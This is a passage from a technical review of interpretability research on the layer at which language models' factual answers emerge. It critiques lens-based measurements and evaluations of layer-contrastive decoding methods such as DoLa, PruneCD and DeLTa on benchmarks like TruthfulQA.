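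As a control, Gao repeated the measurement on SST-2, a task in which the model labels sentences as positive or negative, to test whether late emergence is specific to facts. The share emerging at the final layer was only 0.5 per cent in Qwen and 2.0 per cent in Mistral, but 49.5 per cent in Llama and 100 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. Gao left Pythia and Gemma out of the comparison because they could not do the task without examples, so their figures reflected failure rather than late knowledge. The same caution applies to the TruthfulQA figures, since Qwen, Llama and Mistral all score between 19 and 22 per cent on MC1. SST-2 also has only two possible labels, while a true answer to an open question can begin in many ways.

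The answers that entered the top ten earlier are more informative. In every model except Pythia, which had only about 54 such answers, they emerged on average 72 to 82 per cent of the way through the layers. That is close to where Gupta and colleagues found the first token of longer answers reaching the top. This supports a fairly late appearance, but not a jump at the last layer.

### The tuned-lens check

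Gao also trained a tuned lens for Qwen2.5-7B. It placed 85.7 per cent of answers at the final layer, almost the same share as the logit lens, so Gao concludes that the result is not an artefact of the lens.

However, the two lenses agree on which answers emerge at the final layer little more often than chance would predict, if at all. They gave the same emergence depth for 74.9 per cent of answers, so at most that share can have emerged at the final layer under both. If the lenses were unrelated, they would still both place 0.859 × 0.857, or 73.6 per cent, of answers there by chance. The remaining answers emerged around layer 23 under the logit lens, but the tuned lens's overall mean of 25.1 implies that its remaining answers emerged around layer 8.

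Tuned-lens readings from early layers may depend little on the question the model was asked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of its learned offset, which is the same for every input. If Gao's tuned lens behaved similarly, a common opening word could enter its top ten at layer 8 whatever the question was.

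The matching overall shares are also weak evidence that the answers appear late. Training fits a tuned lens to the model's final output, so a token that ranks low in that output will tend to rank low in the lens at every layer. The shares would probably also match if many of the answers never appeared.

Removing the final normalization did not change the distribution of emergence depths, which Gao takes as evidence that late emergence is a property of the residual stream itself. But normalization mainly divides the whole vector by one number, which cannot change the order of the token scores. Oddly, multiplying the normalized vector by 1.5 raised the share emerging at the final layer to 95.7 per cent, although simple rescaling should not change the order either.

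### An answer's first word

TruthfulQA's answers are mostly sentences, and the first token is often not the factual word. A true answer about swallowing watermelon seeds might begin "The seeds pass through". The answer's emergence depth then shows the layer at which the model starts to predict "The". If the model favors "Nothing" as the first word, the tracked token may never rank highly, even if the model encodes what happens to the seeds. Gao checked later tokens in 100 answers and found that their emergence depths differed from the first token's by less than half a layer on average. But a small difference is to be expected when most values are at the final layer by default.

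In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found a related problem with base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Without worked examples in the prompt, these models often began their replies with a word that led up to the answer. The researchers therefore put three examples before every question and required that the first token belong to an accepted answer in more than 70 per cent of a model's correct replies. All eight of their main models reached at least 96 per cent. They also compared the right token with other answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces, instead of with the whole vocabulary. Gao's main results come from base models, and *MechLens* reports no comparable check.

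The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, suggests that the form of the answer matters a great deal. In this model, 37.3 per cent of answers first appeared at the final layer, down from 85.9 per cent in the base model. If this share measured where the model turns stored facts into predictions, instruction tuning would have had to move that step to an earlier layer for about half of the answers. It seems more likely that the tuned model begins its answers in the expected way more often. Even so, the mean emergence depth was 91 per cent, so the answers that appeared before the final layer did so around layer 24 of 28 on average.

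Gao's MMLU figure of 98.2 per cent at the final layer raises a similar doubt. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the option letters were among the top tokens by the middle of the network after four worked examples. The contrast suggests that Gao's prompts did not lead Qwen to expect the token Gao tracked, although the two studies used different models and lenses.

Gao also reports that "computable" answers emerge earlier than memorized ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers in TruthfulQA's Logical Falsehood category emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while the value for History, Psychology and Weather was exactly 28. A category would also get a value of 28 if none of its answers ever entered the top ten. The wording of the questions may also affect the result, because a model can rank "Yes" and "No" highly after any yes-or-no question even if it doesn't represent which is right.

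### Whether emergence predicts the best intervention

Gao's most practical claim is that emergence depth predicts whether DoLa or steering will work better. The steering method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), applies difference-in-means directions from truthful and untruthful prompts at several layers. Gao reasons that DoLa suits models whose answers become visible only at the end, because it works directly on token probabilities, and that steering suits models whose answers become visible earlier. Gao proposes dividing the two groups by whether about 80 per cent of answers first become visible at the final layer.

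| Model | Share at final layer | MC1, unmodified | MC1, DoLa | MC1, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 20.4 | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 19.0 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.6 |

Steering did better on Mistral and Llama, and DoLa did better on Qwen. The Qwen difference is 2.2 points, or about 18 questions, which Gao reports is not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$). Qwen is the only model above the proposed line, so those 18 questions are the only evidence for the half of the rule that favours DoLa. Gao describes the relationship across the three models as monotonic, but Llama's answers emerge later than Mistral's, and steering's lead over DoLa is larger in Llama (6.0 points) than in Mistral (4.3).

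The differences between DoLa and steering may also be less certain than the published $p$-values suggest. Gao used a two-proportion test to compare DoLa with the unmodified Qwen model. The same test on these differences gives $p$-values of about 0.004 for Llama, 0.05 for Mistral and 0.3 for Qwen, while Gao reports values of below 0.001, 0.001 and 0.069. A paired test, which accounts for both methods being tested on the same questions, could give smaller values, but it requires the results for each question.

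Gao computed the steering directions from 256 pairs of TruthfulQA prompts and then scored the models on all 817 questions, which probably helped steering relative to DoLa. But steering's score on Qwen was still rising at the largest strength tested, so it might have caught up with DoLa at a higher strength.

The comparison is also weak evidence about middle and late layers, because Gao did not choose the steered layers by depth. Gao applied CAA to the layers where the difference vector was longest, and such differences tend to grow as the residual stream grows. In a related analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, activations for correct and hallucinated answers were furthest apart in five layers, 23 to 27. If the next five layers in the ranking were 18 to 22, the ten steered layers were 18 to 27, starting at about 64 per cent of depth. Steering's success on Llama and Mistral is therefore not clear evidence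 for the middle layers.

On Qwen, steering three or five layers had almost no effect, while steering ten raised MC1 by up to 3.4 points. The gain may have come from including lower layers or from the larger total shift. Comparing the effect of steering middle layers with that of steering the same number of late layers, using shifts of the same size relative to the residual stream, could distinguish these explanations.

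Two further results count against the rule. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 37.3 per cent of answers emerged at the final layer, so by the rule steering should have helped, but both methods lowered the model's MC1 score. Gao suggests that the settings needed retuning. CrystalBoost, a steering method Gao designed around the emergence depths, raised MC1 by only 0.5 points on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama.

### Tracking the answer without output words

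Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tracked the answer that a model gives, whether right or wrong, and did so without the unembedding. Rana asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions with 62 recurring answers, such as countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer $a$ and each layer, the average activation at the prompt's last position is the answer's centroid:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

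Here $Q_a$ is the set of training questions to which the model answered $a$, and $h_q$ is the residual stream for question $q$. Rana defines readability as the share of questions about other subjects for which the nearest centroid of the right kind (a country, say) belongs to the answer the model went on to give. The onset is the first layer at which readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak.

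| Model | Onset layer | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 (71%) | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 (62%) | 35% | 74% | 86% |

When Rana shuffled the answers among the questions, readability was only 6 to 8 per cent. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, readability stayed at 94 per cent after Rana removed every direction that the unembedding uses for the words in the 62 answers. The activations therefore contain information about the answer that does not depend on the answer's output direction.

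To test whether the models use this information, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and moved the stream at one layer from the given answer's centroid towards the right one's:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Before the onset, this corrected at most 1 per cent of wrong answers. At 90 per cent of depth, it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random moves of the same length corrected only 2 to 4 per cent. The late moves were larger because centroids lie further apart in later layers, but size does not explain why the early moves failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, enlarging the early moves to 44 per cent of the stream's length corrected no more than 4 per cent of answers.

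These results partly support both views. Early moves fail, which suggests that the answer is not in use at the last position during the first half of the network, or the first two thirds in some models. After that, the answer is readable and usable well before the final layer. But it is not yet fixed, since later moves work better. Just after the onset, half-sized moves corrected only 4 to 16 per cent of wrong answers, which suggests that later layers can often restore the original answer.

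The method needs a closed set of recurring answers, and most of the answers Rana tested were names. For sports, readability jumped by only 7 to 19 percentage points at the onset, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer. Rana also notes that a centroid might represent a plan to produce a particular word, stored in a different form from the word's output direction. Such a plan would still count as an early choice.

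### Ranking the options

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, kept the logit lens but compared only the letters of multiple-choice options. A letter can lead the other three even if hundreds of unrelated tokens rank above it, and emergence depth would miss this. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improved most, using 100 questions from each of four datasets.

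This was usually layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, which is 56 to 80 per cent of the way through each model. The layer hardly changed when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained the Qwen and Llama models further on similar questions or changed the number of options.

After this point, the ranking was more settled in Qwen than in Llama. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's accuracy rose from 26 per cent before layer 25 to 87 per cent after it and ended at 86 per cent, so the later layers barely changed its accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 24 to 63 per cent and ended at 80 per cent, so its later layers still changed many answers.

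Choosing a letter isn't quite the same as recalling a fact. Rana cites evidence that models first select an option by its content and then link it to its letter. If so, the model has chosen an option by the layer where its letter rises, and may have chosen it earlier. When the Qwen model wrote out solutions to math problems, its top token also tended to stabilize around layer 25, though less distinctly.

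### How the unembedding can miss an answer

Only the last layers have to express information in the directions the unembedding uses. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, an earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows.

Suppose that the remaining layers act on the stream roughly like a matrix $J$. Leaving normalization aside, the final difference between the scores of "Olympia" and "Seattle" is $d \cdot J h_\ell$, where $d$ is the difference between their unembedding directions. The logit lens leaves out $J$ and computes $d \cdot h_\ell$. In two dimensions, take

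$$d = (1, 0), \qquad h_\ell = (0, 3), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens gives a difference of 0, so the two cities look equally likely. But $J h_\ell = (3, 3)$, so the final difference is 3 and "Olympia" gets 95 per cent of the two tokens' probability. Changing the stored 3 to −3 would give "Seattle" the same lead. The residual stream therefore already contains the choice, in a direction that doesn't affect the logit lens's output.

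Gurnee and colleagues built a lens on this idea. Their Jacobian lens estimates $J_\ell$ for each layer by averaging, over many texts, how a small change at that layer affects the final layer's stream at the same and later positions:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To answer, the model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24.

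In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the Jacobian lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant" changed the answer to a similar question from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues found that, across several kinds of task, swaps using the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer more often than swaps using those of the logit or tuned lens. So the model can use a concept at depths where the logit lens reads it poorly.

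The spider, however, is only a step towards the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's top tokens rarely matched the model's next token until the last few layers, where the match improved sharply. This is consistent with a late choice of words. But the lens averages effects on later positions as well as the current one, so it is not designed to predict the next token and does so less well than the other two lenses.

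*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example of the meaning appearing before the word, in which a model completes "the best of times" with "worst". A tuned lens showed a component at layer 5 contributing "opposite", but "worst" ranked first only in layers 9 to 11, the last three. The logit lens showed nothing useful before layer 9.

Emergence depth can still be a useful measure of when an answer becomes readable in the vocabulary. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens to the tuned lens because the logit lens shows how close a layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. The answer may be settled well before any layer gets that close.

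### Telling a hidden answer from a late one

Agarwal's method of copying the last position's vector into another prompt can also help show whether the vector already contains the answer in an unreadable form or the answer has not yet reached it. For example, a researcher could copy the vector at layer 20 from "The capital of Washington State is" into the same place in a prompt about Oregon. If the vector already contains the choice of "Olympia", the model should answer "Olympia". If a later layer retrieves the answer from the state's name, it will use Oregon, and the model should answer "Salem". The logit lens could show the same low rank for "Olympia" in both cases.

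In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 vector at "Tower". Copying that vector into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". So the lens's top token need not be the word that the vector leads the model to produce. But the vector comes from the subject's position, as in Agarwal's swaps, so it may simply identify the Eiffel Tower.

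*Look Before You Leap* (2023) used this kind of copying to find a case where the answer does arrive late. Each prompt to the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B contained a text and a question about it. When the copied vector came from a layer before 13, the model still answered the question in its own prompt. When it came from a layer after 27, the model mostly gave the other prompt's answer. At a range of layers in between, the model answered the other prompt's question using its own text, so the last position held the question but not yet the answer. However, the answers in this experiment came from the prompt, not from the model's memory.

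*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a similar test for remembered facts, using a fine-tuned version of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the residual stream began to transfer a remembered answer after layer 18 and transferred it fully after layer 24. An answer taken from the prompt's text transferred later, mainly between layers 24 and 28.

Even when a copied vector determines the answer, the model may still retrieve that answer in a later layer. The vector might contain "Washington" and a request for its capital, which a later MLP then uses to look up "Olympia", much as Lv and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small. To rule this out, one can check whether different questions with the same answer produce similar vectors. Rana did this by computing country centroids from one type of question, such as people's citizenship, and testing them on others, such as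 where towns are. Late in Llama-3.1-8B, these centroids identified the model's answer in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for centroids computed from all types. The people and towns have little in common except the country, so the centroids probably represent the answer.

Several of these measurements exist for 32-layer Llama models with 8 billion parameters, though for different versions and questions.

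| Measurement | Layer |
|---|---|
| Answer readable from centroids (Rana) | 15 |
| Chosen option's letter rises most (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal) | 18 |
| Copied stream starts to carry a remembered answer, then does so fully (*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*) | 18, then 24 |
| Copied last-position vector brings in another subject (Agarwal) | 20 |
| One-token answer tops the tuned lens (Gupta and colleagues) | 20 |
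| Mean emergence depth without default values (Gao) | about 23 |
| Mean emergence depth with default values (Gao) | 29 |

The default values account for most of the difference between Gao's mean and the others. The remaining range runs from about layer 15 to layer 24, and within it the answer first becomes readable and later fully determines the output. In these models, an answer missing from the logit lens's top ten at layer 14 may well be undecided, but at layer 24 its absence is poor evidence of that.

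## Does layer contrast work because facts are added late?

Gao's suggestion to use DoLa on models whose answers emerge late relies on Chuang and colleagues' account of why DoLa works. They claim that DoLa improves factuality and that it does so by amplifying facts that emerge in the late layers. DoLa could improve factuality for another reason, such as fewer refusals. Facts could also emerge late without DoLa helping, if errors emerge at the same time.

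### Replications on other models

Chuang and colleagues ran most of their tests on the original LLaMA models. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers and several values of the plausibility threshold α, then reported the best combination. The table shows percentages for ordinary decoding first, then for DoLa.

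| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
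| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

DoLa clearly helped LLaMA-7B on both benchmarks. It helped Pythia-6.9B on TruthfulQA but not on FACTOR. None of the other eight models improved on MC1, and none gained more than a point on any other measure. Qwen-2-72B, which had the best TruthfulQA scores without DoLa, lost 5 points on MC1 and 17 on MC2.

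### The scoring error

The original evaluation, which left out the softmax, scored an answer by adding up its tokens' log growth ratios:

$$S(a) = \sum_t \log\frac{q_N(a_t)}{q_M(a_t)}$$

Summing log growth over an answer's tokens can favor longer answers. Suppose a false answer has six tokens whose probabilities each grew eightfold, and a true answer has ten whose probabilities each grew fourfold. Their scores are $6 \log 8 \approx 12.5$ and $10 \log 4 \approx 13.9$, so the true answer scores higher even though the probability of each of its tokens grew less.

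The scores in the table above include the softmax, so LLaMA-7B's MC2 gain there is about half the published gain. The softmax also lowers LLaMA-7B's MC3 score with DoLa from 32 to 28.

Da Silva and colleagues also showed that length can raise scores without any contrast between layers. They made all the final layer's logits positive and summed them without a softmax. Adding a positive constant to each logit before summing raised all three TruthfulQA scores, and subtracting one lowered them.

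### When right and wrong answers rise together

To see why DoLa failed on most models, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both stayed low through much of the network and began to rise at the same layer.

DoLa's preference between two tokens depends on how their relative probability changes between the premature layer and the final one. For "Olympia" ($o$) and "Seattle" ($s$), the difference in their scores is

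$$F(o) - F(s) = \log\frac{q_N(o)}{q_N(s)} - \log\frac{q_M(o)}{q_M(s)}$$

Suppose the premature layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.02 and "Olympia" 0.0175, and the final layer gives them 0.40 and 0.35. Both probabilities have grown by a factor of 20, so DoLa gives each token 50 per cent. If both had started at 0.00001 instead, "Seattle" would keep its final-layer lead. DoLa favours "Olympia" only if it was proportionally further behind "Seattle" at the premature layer than at the final layer.

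This result is consistent with the finding that answers gain probability late. It suggests that wrong answers also gain probability late, as the surnames that rose alongside "Sun" did in LLaMA-2-7B. But probabilities that start rising at the same layer can grow by different factors, and averages over many questions can hide differences on individual ones.

A test on individual questions would be more informative. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) runs such a test on models that take images as well as text. It ranks a model's "yes" answers by how strongly the contrast pushes against them, then checks whether the hallucinated ones rank highest. For DoLa, one could check whether the change in relative probability favours the right answer more often on questions the model gets wrong.

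### Which layer DoLa subtracts

For each token, DoLa is supposed to find the layer after which the model adds the relevant knowledge, but it often picks the earliest layer available. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, DoLa consistently chose layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the candidates were the upper half of the model, and layer 0 when they were the lower half. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa picked layer 16 in over 80 per cent of cases in the original LLaMA-7B.

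Even when the candidate layers come from the upper half of the model, the contrast includes growth in the middle layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, a specific answer becomes dominant at the last position around layer 20, and DoLa would raise that answer's score because of this growth even if nothing useful happened after layer 26.

The early predictions may also contain too little information for a useful contrast. Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions on 1,000 trivia prompts. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. It averaged 1.37 for the final layer and 11.75 for the layer DoLa subtracted, which is close to the 11.76 or so of an even distribution over the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

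Subtracting an even distribution changes nothing. If every one of the $V$ tokens has probability $1/V$ at the premature layer, then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log q_N(x) - \log\frac{1}{V}\Big) = q_N(x)$$

This could explain why four models in the replication scored the same with and without DoLa on all three TruthfulQA measures. In such a model, DoLa can affect the output only through the plausibility threshold and the repetition penalty.

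A model may have an answer at layer 16 even if its prediction there is flat. Rana could read the answer from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 15 without using the unembedding. DoLa's failure on these models is therefore also weak evidence against the idea that facts are added late, because DoLa may be subtracting the prediction of a layer whose answer the unembedding cannot decode.

### Removing layers instead of stopping early

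Yu and colleagues' alternative, PruneCD, skips a few layers and runs the rest, including the last. It compares the full model's distribution $p_e$ with the pruned model's distribution $p_a$:

$$\log p_e(x) - \lambda \log p_a(x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. Yu and colleagues removed layers one at a time and chose those whose removal lowered MC1 most. On average, the pruned model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27, and 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

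| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| True-times-informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

PruneCD's large gain in the true-times-informative score overstates the improvement in factual knowledge. It often produced "I have no comment" followed by a short explanation, which the graders counted as both truthful and informative. On TriviaQA, where an answer must match the reference, the gain was half a point.

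In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the removed layers were 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32, so the contrast captures what early and lower-middle layers contribute to the final prediction. Removing those layers also changes the input to every later layer, so the result does not show that the removed layers store the facts, but it does show that a useful contrast does not require facts to be added late.

### Choosing the layer by attention

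Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's formula but chose the premature layer from attention patterns. Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. Entropy-Max picks the layer with the most widely spread attention, and Entropy-Min picks the one with the most concentrated attention. Each cell of the table gives MC1, then MC2.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Entropy-Max | Entropy-Min |
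|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3, 40.4 | 34.6, 56.5 | 34.1, 56.2 | 34.0, 55.4 | 33.4, 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3, 42.7 | 30.5, 59.0 | 32.2, 61.5 | 32.1, 60.4 | 30.2, 60.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8, 46.5 | 33.3, 58.7 | 32.3, 59.0 | 31.0, 59.7 | 32.4, 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8, 48.0 | 35.1, 56.3 | 35.0, 56.4 | 35.0, 56.3 | 35.0, 56.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6, 49.1 | 35.6, 57.4 | 35.6, 57.5 | 35.5, 57.4 | 35.5, 57.4 |

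The attention rules matched DoLa on most measures and often beat it on MC2, so DoLa's divergence measure is not especially good at finding the layer where a fact enters. In Mistral-7B, the choice of layer made almost no difference, even though DoLa used candidate layers from the lower half of the model and Attention-JSD used layers from the upper half.

The gains on Mistral also conflict with the results of Da Silva and colleagues, who found none. Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol. If they also left out the softmax, a nearly uniform early-layer distribution over Mistral's 32,000 tokens would add about 10.4 to an answer's score for every token. The longest answer would then usually score highest, regardless of which layer the rule picked.

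With DoLa, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B all scored about 35 on MC1 and 56 to 57 on MC2, although their ordinary scores were much further apart. This also suggests that the DoLa scores mostly reflect answer length, since such scores would be similar for every model given the same answers.

Length is a less plausible explanation for the results on FACTOR, where the false continuations are small edits of the true one. All four methods raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the Wikipedia examples from 58.3 per cent to between 62.0 and 62.6 per cent. The improvement looks real, but it hardly depends on how the premature layer is chosen. However, DoLa lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the news examples from 67.7 to 46.5 per cent.

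### The threshold and the repetition penalty

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that separates the effect of DoLa's contrast from that of its plausibility threshold. The control discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability and samples from the rest using the final layer's probabilities. The table shows accuracy with this threshold alone, with DoLa, and with DeLTa, the method the paper introduces.

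| Task and model | Ordinary | Threshold only | DoLa, lower half | DoLa, upper half | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
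| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |

DoLa often beat ordinary sampling, but it did worse than the threshold alone in every row. The same was true on Natural Questions. On these tasks, the contrast itself made the answers worse. Ordinary sampling, in the first column, is an imperfect baseline because He and colleagues applied the repetition penalty to every other method. The comparison between DoLa and the threshold alone does not have this problem.

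The threshold can help because He and colleagues sampled at a fairly high temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a chance of being chosen. It has no effect on a model that always takes its top token. Yu and colleagues compared DoLa with such a baseline and found that it changed TriviaQA accuracy by at most 0.3 points in each of three Llama models.

DoLa has performed better on written answers to TruthfulQA, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DoLa on five newer models and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers.

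| Model | Truthful | Informative | True-times-informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 → 46.8 | 66.6 → 87.2 | 28.0 → 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.4 → 66.2 | 64.9 → 78.2 | 37.9 → 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.1 → 61.4 | 51.9 → 68.1 | 28.1 → 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0 → 53.9 | 79.9 → 83.0 | 42.4 → 44.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 64.3 → 59.2 | 87.3 → 81.8 | 56.1 → 48.4 |

The multiple-choice scoring error cannot explain these gains. In the four models that improved, informativeness rose more than truthfulness, so much of the improvement probably comes from fewer refusals. Three of these models also became clearly more truthful.

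The repetition penalty could contribute to the drop in refusals. The standard TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and a penalty on words already in the text would make that reply less likely. The control run by He and colleagues, which used the threshold and penalty without contrast, gives this idea mixed support, since informativeness rose from 90.1 to 95.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 95.3 to 81.1 per cent in Mistral-7B. In the same tests, DoLa with lower-half candidate layers had a true-times-informative score 1 to 2 points higher than the threshold alone.

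### Common words and sharper predictions

DoLa might also help by penalizing common words. If an early layer mainly reflects how often words occur, subtracting it favours rarer and more specific ones. Suppose the premature layer gives "Seattle" 0.02 and "Olympia" 0.005 because "Seattle" is the more common word. If their final probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, they have grown by factors of 20 and 70, and "Olympia" gets 78 per cent. The correction works here, but it would also favour a wrong answer that happened to be the rarer word.

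Gupta and colleagues found that frequent tokens dominate early predictions in Pythia, which fits this explanation. However, they used the tuned lens, whereas DoLa uses the plain unembedding. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distribution DoLa subtracts is so even that it has little frequency bias to remove. A direct test would replace the premature layer with a fixed list of word frequencies. If DoLa worked just as well, its gains would not depend on when facts are added.

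Sharpening, which means giving more probability to tokens that already lead, is a less likely explanation for DoLa's gains. It can happen in other forms of contrastive decoding. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the general formula as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{+} + \alpha(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the preferred and the contrasting logits, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast. If $z^{-}$ is the same for every token, the formula multiplies the preferred logits by $1 + \alpha$, which sharpens the distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, "Seattle" would go from 53 to 57 per cent of the two cities' combined probability. DoLa lacks the separate $z^{+}$ term. If the premature layer is a flatter version of the final one with the same ranking, DoLa makes the prediction flatter too. Its threshold does concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which is the part that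 helped in He and colleagues' control.

### Later layer-contrast methods

Supporters of layer contrast can reply that DoLa is a crude first version. Papers on several successors report gains on newer models, but these methods change more than the choice of layer.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes SLED's adjustment to the final logits as an approximate gradient step. *SLED* reports gains, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests the method changed the true-times-informative score by less than 3 points in four of the models and lowered it by 14 points in GLM-4-9B. They had to update the SLED code for newer models, which may account for some of the difference.

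DeLTa fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers, then uses the line's value at the final layer or half a layer beyond it. Going beyond the final layer seems to apply the late-layer view directly, since it gives an extra boost to a token whose logit is still rising. But in He and colleagues' validation runs, this was the better choice in only 2 of 15 combinations of model and task, both on TruthfulQA.

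In the other 13 cases, DeLTa smooths the final prediction. If a token's logits in the last three layers are 0, 0 and 3, the line's value at the final layer is 2.5, so the method weakens a sudden late rise. In five of these cases, the line covers only the last two layers, so it passes exactly through both points and DeLTa returns the final logits unchanged. This makes it identical to the threshold-only control, and its scores match the control's. DeLTa's clearest advantage over the control was on StrategyQA, where it scored 3 to 6 points higher. It did not beat the control on TriviaQA or Natural Questions in any model.

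Zhang and colleagues' method, ActLCD, applies the contrast only at tokens chosen by a policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning on text labeled to show where the contrast should be active. ActLCD raised the true-times-informative score by 1 to 20 points in all five models, and also improved results on StrategyQA and GSM8K. This is the best evidence that layer contrast helps at some tokens. But the labels add information that DoLa does not have, and the gains do not show that the chosen tokens are those whose facts are added late. A simpler rule, which applied the contrast only when the model was confident, did worse than ordinary decoding on StrategyQA in four of the five models.

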